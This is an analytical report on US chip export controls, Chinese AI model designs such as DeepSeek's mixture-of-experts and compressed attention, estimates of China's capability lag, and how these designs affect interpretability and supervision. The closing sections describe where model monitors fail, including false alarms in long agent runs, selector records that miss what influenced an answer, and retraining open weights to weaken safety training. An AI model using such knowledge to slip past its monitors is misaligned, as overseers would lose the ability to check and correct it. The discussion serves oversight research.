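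The ban also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that these products will be hard to track, and that private and personal use remains legal. Huxiu expects DeepSeek, which had no US government customers, to lose almost no revenue directly. The larger effect could be on American software companies, which can no longer build DeepSeek into products they sell to these agencies. Huxiu reports that Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen are named as concerns, but the order doesn't ban them.

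It is unclear whether the phrase "DeepSeek implementations" covers models like Mistral Large 3, which has DeepSeek's architecture but parameters that Mistral trained itself. An agency could read the phrase as covering only DeepSeek's own models, or also its code libraries. In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that K3 had started an argument in Silicon Valley over a broader ban on all Chinese open models.

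China has proposed its own export limits. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft's annex would restrict any model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks among the world's ten best on major public tests. Exporters of such a model would need a licence. As of 28 October, the ministries had not published a final list, and the comment period was due to run until 15 November.

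The draft leaves most current forms of access open. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that foreigners could still use the models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would require a licence. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to the commerce ministry, new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Technology that is already public, including the published forms of MLA and fine-grained MoE, would be exempt.

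Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any technology on the draft list. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the same account as saying that AI companies can carry on business as usual. However, registration is not a licence, and the ministries could still tighten the rules. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

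The parameter threshold affects MoE models most, because they have many parameters for the amount of computation they use. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion, both exceed it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a tenth of the computing threshold. A model a quarter larger would reach the parameter threshold but remain far below the computing threshold.

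## Did officials intend, foresee or control the effect on model design?

China's draft would regulate the number of parameters in a model. The American chip controls restrict hardware, so any effect they have on model design is indirect. Officials could have foreseen such an effect without wanting it, or wanted it without being able to control it, so intent, foresight and control each need their own evidence.

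### What officials said they wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the October 2022 rule by writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. The Bureau intended to limit China's ability to "obtain advanced computing chips" and to develop AI for such purposes. It did not mention model design in its statement of aims.

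A weapons laboratory and a chatbot company can use the same chip, so the Bureau restricted sales to China as a whole. A rule about weapons and surveillance therefore also covered DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a broader aim in a speech (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in fundamental ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. He mentioned algorithms once, naming algorithmic design, along with hardware and large datasets, as a source of scientific discoveries. He didn't suggest that export controls might change algorithms.

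The 2022 limit on links between chips suggests that officials had large models in mind, since links matter most when many chips work together. A year later, the Bureau explicitly compared chips by how well they could train AI models. In both cases, officials were concerned with how much training Chinese developers could do. Neither the Bureau's stated aims nor Sullivan's speech suggests that officials wanted to make those developers build models differently.

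### Who expected Chinese developers to adapt?

Sullivan's speech suggests how he expected a country to respond to export controls. He praised the sanctions on Russia for forcing it to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. In this example, the country adapts by using worse parts, which counts as a success for the controls. He didn't discuss whether engineers limited to worse parts might find better methods.

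Chinese companies' turn to domestic chips was easy to predict. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in May 2023 that if Chinese companies couldn't buy American chips, they would build their own. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he was right, at least about chips for inference.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023, eight months before DeepSeek published its fine-grained mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, that Chinese companies were studying ways to build advanced AI with fewer or weaker chips and to combine different kinds of chips. An economist who knew the theory of induced innovation could have predicted in 2022 that engineers would try to save computing power, but not that they would do so with small experts or a compressed cache.

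Even later forecasts were vague about how efficiency would improve. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas expected China to look for "fundamental breakthroughs in compute-efficient AI algorithms" that would make chip controls matter less. He mentions events from June 2024, by which time DeepSeek had published both fine-grained MoE and multi-head latent attention (MLA). He also thought China might turn to chips that imitate the brain, replace silicon with materials such as graphene, or spread training across distant data centres. DeepSeek instead kept the transformer and Nvidia's chips and found efficiencies within them.

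Analysts therefore foresaw that Chinese companies would adapt, and some foresaw the general direction. No forecast discussed here anticipated the particular designs.

### Did later rules steer the designs?

If officials had controlled the effect on design, changing the rules should have changed the models. The best test of this came in October 2023, when the Bureau stopped limiting links between chips and tightened its limits on arithmetic. Developers who had to switch from the H800 to the H20 had less reason to reduce traffic and memory use, and more reason to reduce arithmetic.

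The models show no such change. DeepSeek-V4 saves both arithmetic and memory on long texts, which its engineers attributed to demand for longer texts. The model is a weak test, because DeepSeek hasn't said that it trained a major model on H20s. Pangu Ultra MoE is a better test, because Huawei designed it for a very different chip. Its dimensions still ended up close to those of DeepSeek-V3.

The later rules had a clearer effect on hardware, as developers rented chips abroad or turned to Huawei's Ascend chips, but that change is still incomplete. Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, found that most teams still trained on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's only for inference.

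Officials responded to what companies did with chips, most recently by restricting rented ones. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing a law firm, reports that anyone who supplies American chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if that centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The two figures represent the same computing power because the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, calculates about 2.3 times as fast as the H100.

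Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take 750 H100s about a year at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers. A Chinese customer within that limit may train any kind of model, dense or MoE, with any attention method.

Z.ai's latest model also shows that a design released after a rule is not necessarily a response to it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, four days after the new rule took effect. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times as large. The company must have done most of this work before the rule existed. It may have been preparing for tighter limits, but it could equally have wanted a cheaper model.

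### How large is the gap in computing power?

The controls could have achieved what officials wanted even if they affected model design in ways nobody expected. The most direct measure of their success is how much computing power China has compared with the United States.

Harithas projected that American companies would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, or 24 per cent of the two countries' combined total. He used data from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The Chinese figure consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million later Nvidia chips made for China, and 1.9 million Ascends. It leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

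Counting chips makes China's position look better than it was, because many of its chips are slow. If all 1.9 million of the later Nvidia chips were H20s, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 284,000 H100s. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the United States had nearly eight times as much usable computing power as China in early 2026, which leaves China with about 11 per cent of the combined total.

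The controls don't account for the whole gap. American companies also had far more money to spend on chips, and Harithas describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is building up computing power in the United States and allied countries. But the controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips even when they had the money, as Liang Wenfeng complained in 2024.

Harithas argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether a single Chinese developer can gather enough to compete. He thought China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. DeepSeek has far fewer, the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, if the minutes of its 2026 investor meeting are right. Harithas expected the controls to matter more by 2030, when a single leading model might need millions of chips and a mixture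 of smuggled, weakened and domestic ones would no longer be enough.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Sullivan wanted the US to have a large lead, but its lead in AI capability is estimated in months. The estimates differ partly because the testers measured different things.

DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. On standard tests, V4-Pro did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and slightly worse than the newer GPT-5.4.

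The US testing centre CAISI evaluated the same model in April 2026 and put the lag at about eight months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers nine tests in five fields, from mathematics to computer security. CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

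Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 more points triple the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 12.5 times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

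The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one public mathematics test, V4-Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate software from one programming language to another, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can't tune a model to tests they haven't seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it knew the results, while DeepSeek selected the ones in its own report. But CAISI isn't neutral either, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. It did reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

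CAISI's earlier evaluations also found Chinese models behind. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was the most capable from China but trailed the leading American ones. The comparison has changed more on cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found that older DeepSeek models cost more and performed worse than American ones. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

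The lag also varies by subject. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers measured, among other things, how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

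Moonshot improved on this quickly. In October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks that the British testers had built. Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats AISI's July estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at attacking computers, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but Lambert considers Moonshot's and Zhipu's open models the best in the world.

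Lambert put the gap at six to nine months on standard tests and expected it to widen, perhaps to a year. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. That forecast is only a month more than the lag CAISI had measured in the spring.

| Source | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | April 2026 | Standard reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
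| NIST | May 2026 | Nine tests in five fields, some of them private | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models at attacking computers | 4 to 7 months |
| Huxiu | July 2026 | Lambert's assessment of standard tests | 6 to 9 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Forecast | Up to 9 months |

The lag may grow if Chinese developers release models less often. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the usual six months between its major models could become a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, as The Business Times reported. Doubling the interval from six months to a year would add about three months to the average lag, if each new model were still equally far behind the American ones on release. The average lag is three months longer than the lag on release day when a new model comes out every six months, and six months longer when one comes out every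 year.

Efficient designs can undermine the Bureau's aim of keeping China from particular uses of AI without reducing the American advantage that Sullivan wanted. Suppose an American developer has 100,000 chips, a Chinese one has 20,000, and both adopt a published design that halves the necessary computation. The American developer still has five times as much computing capacity, so its advantage in Sullivan's sense is intact. But a surveillance system that used to require 30,000 chips now requires 15,000, so the Chinese developer can build it.

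On the available evidence, the controls helped maintain a large US lead in computing power, but the US lead in model capability remained small. Nobody knows how small it would have been without them. The Bureau's stated reason for the first rule was to slow China's weapons programmes, and public tests of commercial models provide little evidence of whether the controls did so.

### Could distillation explain the small lag?

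Either efficient designs or distillation could explain how Chinese developers stayed only a few months behind US developers despite having few chips. A developer that distills trains on the answers of a stronger model, so it has to wait until that model is available but can then skip some of the expensive work that went into it. It would stay a few months behind regardless of the architecture it used.

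American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that analysts don't consider such training the only explanation for the narrowing gap. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which competes with these companies, blamed distillation in July and asked for tighter export controls.

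tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. They would rather know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A developer that relies mostly on distillation would have to slow down too, because it would run out of stronger models to learn from. One that relies on its own research could catch up. The present lag, measured in months, is the same in both cases.

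Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was part of the reason. The new chip rule can hardly have caused Z.ai to miss that date, since it took effect only on 19 November, but the same person said the rule could delay the model further, into 2027.

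Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*), which suggests that it found distillation useful. But KIberblick also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. All these accounts come from unnamed insiders, and they don't show how far distillation explains why the lag is small.

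Distillation can't explain the designs themselves, because copying a model's answers doesn't reveal how to build MLA.

### Can a government choose the direction?

People often conclude from this case that governments can change AI architectures but can't choose the direction of the change. The argument has three premises: the controls changed architectures, the US government didn't choose the direction, and it couldn't have chosen it.

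There is limited evidence that the controls changed model architecture. They most clearly affected training methods and software, which aren't part of a model's architecture. They also helped keep the number of active parameters small, but their link to fine-grained MoE and MLA is weak.

It is much better established that the government didn't choose a direction for model design. Officials didn't even decide which resource would be scarce, because Nvidia could have met the 2022 rule by reducing its chips' computing speed. Nvidia chose instead to reduce the bandwidth of the links between chips, which led DeepSeek to give up tensor parallelism in training.

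The claim that the government couldn't have chosen goes further than one case can support. A limit on chips leaves a developer with this problem:

choose the design d that maximises P(d), subject to R(d) ≤ L

The government sets a limit on a scarce resource, and engineers choose among the designs that fit within it, looking for the best performance. The limit doesn't specify a design, but it can favour some over others. For example, a strict limit on memory would encourage small caches, and a strict limit on arithmetic would encourage models with few active parameters. A government with good technical advice could have aimed for a broad effect like these, but it would have had trouble predicting the details.

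Purchasing rules and standards can do more, because they can require a product to have a particular property. In the formula, they require d to belong to an approved set. Sullivan's speech includes an example of a government backing a particular architecture, Open RAN, which was one of the technologies the United States was promoting with its allies for 5G. In this type of mobile network, the parts connect through open interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment from several suppliers.

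Governments have sometimes succeeded with such methods. In 1997 the US standards agency NIST published requirements for a new encryption standard and invited cryptographers to submit designs. In 2000 it chose a Belgian design, which now protects much of the world's internet traffic. The Defense Department had less success with Ada, a programming language it commissioned and then required for its own new software in the 1990s. Most commercial programmers used other languages, and the department dropped the requirement in 1997. A government's purchases influence a whole industry only if they make up a large enough share of the market or other buyers want the same thing.

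For AI models, the closest current example is the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek's products, but it doesn't require an alternative design. An agency that wanted to influence architecture would have to require the desired property in its contracts, and few buyers could justify paying for a worse model because it had that property.

### The European satellites without American parts

An earlier American export rule also changed what foreign engineers built. In the 1990s, American satellite companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. It moved commercial communications satellites to the munitions list, and from March 1999 exporters needed a State Department licence. The controls also applied to American components in foreign satellites, so a European manufacturer that used these parts needed American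 permission to send its satellite to China for launch.

The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with a version of its Spacebus satellite that contained no controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. Congress had wanted to keep American space technology away from China, but the rule also gave European companies a reason to stop buying American parts.

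Engineers had a clearer way to respond to the satellite rule than to the chip controls. The rule restricted parts because of where they came from, so the obvious response was to find the same parts elsewhere. The satellites still did the same work in the same orbits, with components from other suppliers. The American government kept some influence, however. Thales Alenia gave up the product line in 2013 after a dispute over whether some of its components had needed American licences. The United States relaxed the satellite rule the following year but kept the ban on exports to China.

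The nearest equivalent in AI is the move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. In both cases, the restriction gave foreign companies a reason to replace an American component, but the product's overall design changed little. The replacement is harder for AI developers because Huawei still can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, whereas a European satellite maker could buy most parts from established suppliers.

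## Do these designs make models easier or harder to inspect and supervise?

DeepSeek adopted fine-grained mixture-of-experts (MoE) and compressed attention to save computation and memory, but these designs also matter for safety because they change what researchers find when they look inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Recent studies suggest that single neurons are easier to interpret in MoE models than in dense ones, but that it is harder to trace how one part of an MoE model affects the rest. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

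### Do sparse models mix fewer concepts?

A neuron in a language model is one of the intermediate numbers that the feed-forward part computes. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one concept, but a neuron in a dense model often responds to several unrelated ones. The model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses the same neurons for several concepts, which researchers call superposition.

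MoE might reduce superposition, because each expert handles only some of the tokens. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with toy models that compressed 100 input numbers into 20 and then restored them. Superposition was greatest in a dense model and fell each time they divided the 20 numbers among more experts (4, 10 and then 20). But the dense model restored the inputs more accurately than models with few experts, so superposition helped it.

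Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found a similar pattern in real language models. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, using between one and 64 neurons from each of 12 models. One neuron was often almost enough in MoE models, but one-neuron classifiers did much worse in dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE model with about 1 billion active parameters, had cleaner neurons than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters.

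The advantage was smaller in Mixtral, where each token uses a quarter of the experts, than in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, where each token uses a sixteenth (8 of 128). DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro use even smaller shares of their experts, so their neurons would be cleaner still if the trend continued. Herbst and colleagues expect their findings to hold for V3, but they lacked the memory and computing power to test that model.

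The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. Each expert's classifiers used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The results also come from the best expert in the best layer, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has one feed-forward network per layer.

Dense models also have many fairly clean neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward network using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. In the later layers of the dense models it covers, 14 to 59 per cent of active units closely matched a single neuron in the original model.

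Even when the neurons inside each expert are easy to interpret, the layer's output may not be, because a standard MoE layer, the kind DeepSeek's models use, adds the outputs of all the chosen experts together. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 10 billion tokens and had a language model describe what each number in a layer's output responded to. They then scored how specific each description was on new passages. The standard MoE model scored 0.268, worse than the dense model's 0.375. A modified MoE in which each expert writes to its own part of the output scored 0.523, but it predicted text less well than the standard MoE (a loss of 2.42 against 2.22).

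*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) also describes an MoE model built to be easy to interpret. The model predicted text better than GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is weak by current standards.

### Do experts have readable roles?

If each expert had one clear role, a researcher could describe a model expert by expert, which is much less work than going neuron by neuron. Herbst and colleagues tried this with three MoE models. For each expert they studied, they gave a language model the 20 passages in which the expert had the strongest effect and asked for a one-sentence description of its role. To test the description, a language model used it to sort 20 other passages, ten that had activated the expert and ten that had activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX,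 a system for typesetting formulas, and one in Qwen3 deals with Iranian provinces and districts.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, concluded that most experts have many unrelated roles. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal numbers down into thousands of separate features. For each expert in a layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for random features. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

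Lasy and colleagues suggest that subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may add to the effect. When a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router still has to spread the tokens over all the experts, so it splits each subject among several of them.

Much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from how they scored their descriptions. Both used the F1 score:

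F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the chosen passages that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct passages that the scorer chose. With ten correct passages out of 20, a scorer that chooses everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 correct passages out of 100, where choosing everything gives an F1 of 0.26. On this harder test, their descriptions, which cover several subjects per expert, scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for Herbst and colleagues' method. A one-sentence label seems to describe what an expert does when it is most active but leave out much of what it does otherwise.

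Inferring what a model is doing from the experts it uses is also risky. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) measured which experts in three MoE models were activated by 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. In gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts in the later layers. The patterns diverged only as the model wrote its answer, so a supervisor who checked only how it processed the prompt would have missed the difference.

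There is little evidence on the largest models. *DBES* (2026) compared how DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters route texts on different subjects. R1 sends these texts to very similar experts in the first layer, then to steadily more different ones in later layers. In the Qwen model, the routing diverges in the middle layers and becomes more similar again at the end. R1's routing therefore depends on the subject, but this doesn't mean that a person could name any one expert's role.

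Some experts are active whatever the text is about, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls them a "standing committee". DeepSeek's shared expert is always active by design, so researchers learn nothing about a text from seeing that expert active.

### How research tools have to change

Researchers often test what a part of a model does by altering it and seeing how the output changes. Testing every part takes too long, so they use gradients to predict which alterations will matter. A gradient measures how much the output changes for a small change in a number inside the model.

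The prediction can fail if the change makes a later layer choose a different expert. Suppose a layer uses one expert per token, and experts A and B have scores of 0.51 and 0.49. If a change in an earlier layer reverses those scores, the layer runs B instead of A and its output changes abruptly. The researcher measured the gradient while A was running, so it contains no information about B's output.

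Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B and predicted how each model's preference between two answers would shift. Nearly all the error in these predictions came from later layers switching experts in response. When the researchers prevented this switching, the error fell by about 99 per cent in both models, although the replacements kept more than 90 per cent of their usual effect.

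Xu and colleagues' own method also estimates which experts an alteration will bring in. It reduced the error by 60 to 63 per cent for Qwen and by 22 to 47 per cent for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. So far it takes more computation than altering the model and running it. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that one or two of the eight active experts made most of the contribution in the three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B it examined, so inspection might take less work.

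In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own stored keys and values, so a researcher can read or change one head's without changing the others'. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores one compressed vector that all the heads share. A researcher can still compute each head's keys and values from that vector, but altering it affects every head.

DeepSeek-V4's attention is harder to inspect because the model has no separate keys and values to recover and it merges neighbouring tokens. When an attention head reads an entry in one of the heavily compressed layers, a researcher knows only that it read something from a passage of 128 tokens.

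S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model and compared what simple classifiers could recover from the compressed vector in one layer with what they could recover from the model's full set of numbers for the same token. They describe the paper, *Through the Bottleneck*, as the first study of this kind on MLA.

| What the classifier had to identify | From the compressed vector | From the full numbers |
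|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Which of 16 sections of the text it is in | 21.7% | 37.2% |

S and colleagues conclude that the vector keeps content and discards position. But the section could be identified more often than the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing, so some information about position remains. They trained only one model, had no comparable model with ordinary attention, and note that DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,800 times as large.

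### What a sparse-attention selector reveals

In a sparse-attention model such as V3.2, an operator could record which earlier tokens each layer's indexer picks. This record would be good evidence of which tokens a layer did not attend to directly at a given step, but much weaker evidence of which tokens the model used.

The list of selected tokens is not a reliable record of what influenced an answer. A selected token may have had no effect, because the main attention can give it a weight close to zero. Tokens missing from one layer's list may still have mattered, because each layer makes its own selection and V4's heavily compressed layers read every entry. Information also moves between tokens. If an instruction on the first page affects a summary that the model writes on page fifty, the selector may later pick only the summary. The selector's scores rank text by estimated relevance but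 don't show why it was chosen.

Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, tried a method that people can follow more easily. They divided long texts into numbered sections of about 2,000 tokens and asked the model to write down, as part of its reasoning, which sections it was about to read. Software then hid the other sections from the layers that normally read the whole text. On 15 tasks, Gemma-4-31B read 45.8 per cent fewer tokens with this method, and its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Qwen-3.6-27B read 19.6 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

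Ho and colleagues designed the method to save computation, but it could also help supervisors. The model states what it will read and software enforces that statement, which makes it more trustworthy than an ordinary explanation. It still isn't a complete record of what the model reads, because the model can retrieve the full text at any time and always has access to what it has already written.

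### Longer records to check

The designs also affect supervision indirectly, by making longer written reasoning and longer agent runs cheaper to run. V4 can handle a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. A longer record gives supervisors more evidence if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its result, but they can't read all of it themselves.

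Staff can have another model check the record, but long runs can produce many false alarms. Suppose this monitor wrongly raises an alarm at one step in a thousand. About one in ten agent runs of 100 steps would have a false alarm, while a run of 10,000 steps would have about ten. If the staff can't investigate them all, they have to make the monitor less sensitive and will miss more real problems.

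Processing long context with fewer computing resources also helps the monitor, which can read a whole run at once. A model with a shorter context has to check the run in pieces and may miss a problem that is visible only across several of them. Both effects are plausible, but this reasoning is based on which tasks the designs make less computationally demanding, not on experiments that counted how many problems supervisors caught.

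### Exact reruns of DeepSeek-V4

V4 also has a feature that clearly helps investigators. Running a model twice on the same input often gives slightly different numbers, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of the additions can vary. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On an AI chip, the order can depend on which other requests the chip is processing. The difference is tiny, but it can change the choice between two words with almost equal probabilities, or two experts with almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

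According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company wrote programs that add numbers in a fixed order. This makes training repeatable and keeps a token's output identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch. The engineers wanted easier debugging and consistent behaviour between training and use. To get this, they largely gave up two common methods of speeding up calculations and had to recover the lost speed in other ways, so scarce computing power can hardly have been the motive.

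An investigator could use these programs to replay an incident, change one sentence in the prompt and be confident that any difference came from that change. The investigator would also need the same hardware and settings, the random numbers used to choose the model's words and, for an agent, a record of every web page and program output it received. A company that runs V4 with other software doesn't automatically get exact reruns.

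### What open weights allow

Studies of this kind require access to a model's weights, which outsiders have for DeepSeek's models but not for the leading closed ones. Even with the weights, the size of the models limits what outsiders can do. Herbst, Lasy and Xu and their colleagues examined the experts inside MoE language models less than a tenth the size of V3.

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, including in ways that weaken its safety training, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. The developer of a closed model keeps control over changes, but outsiders have to rely largely on the developer's account of what is inside. Herbst and colleagues warn that tools for finding out what each expert does could help people tamper with a model as well as check it. They also advise against treating expert labels as a guarantee of safety, because a short description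 can leave out how an expert behaves on other prompts or together with other experts.
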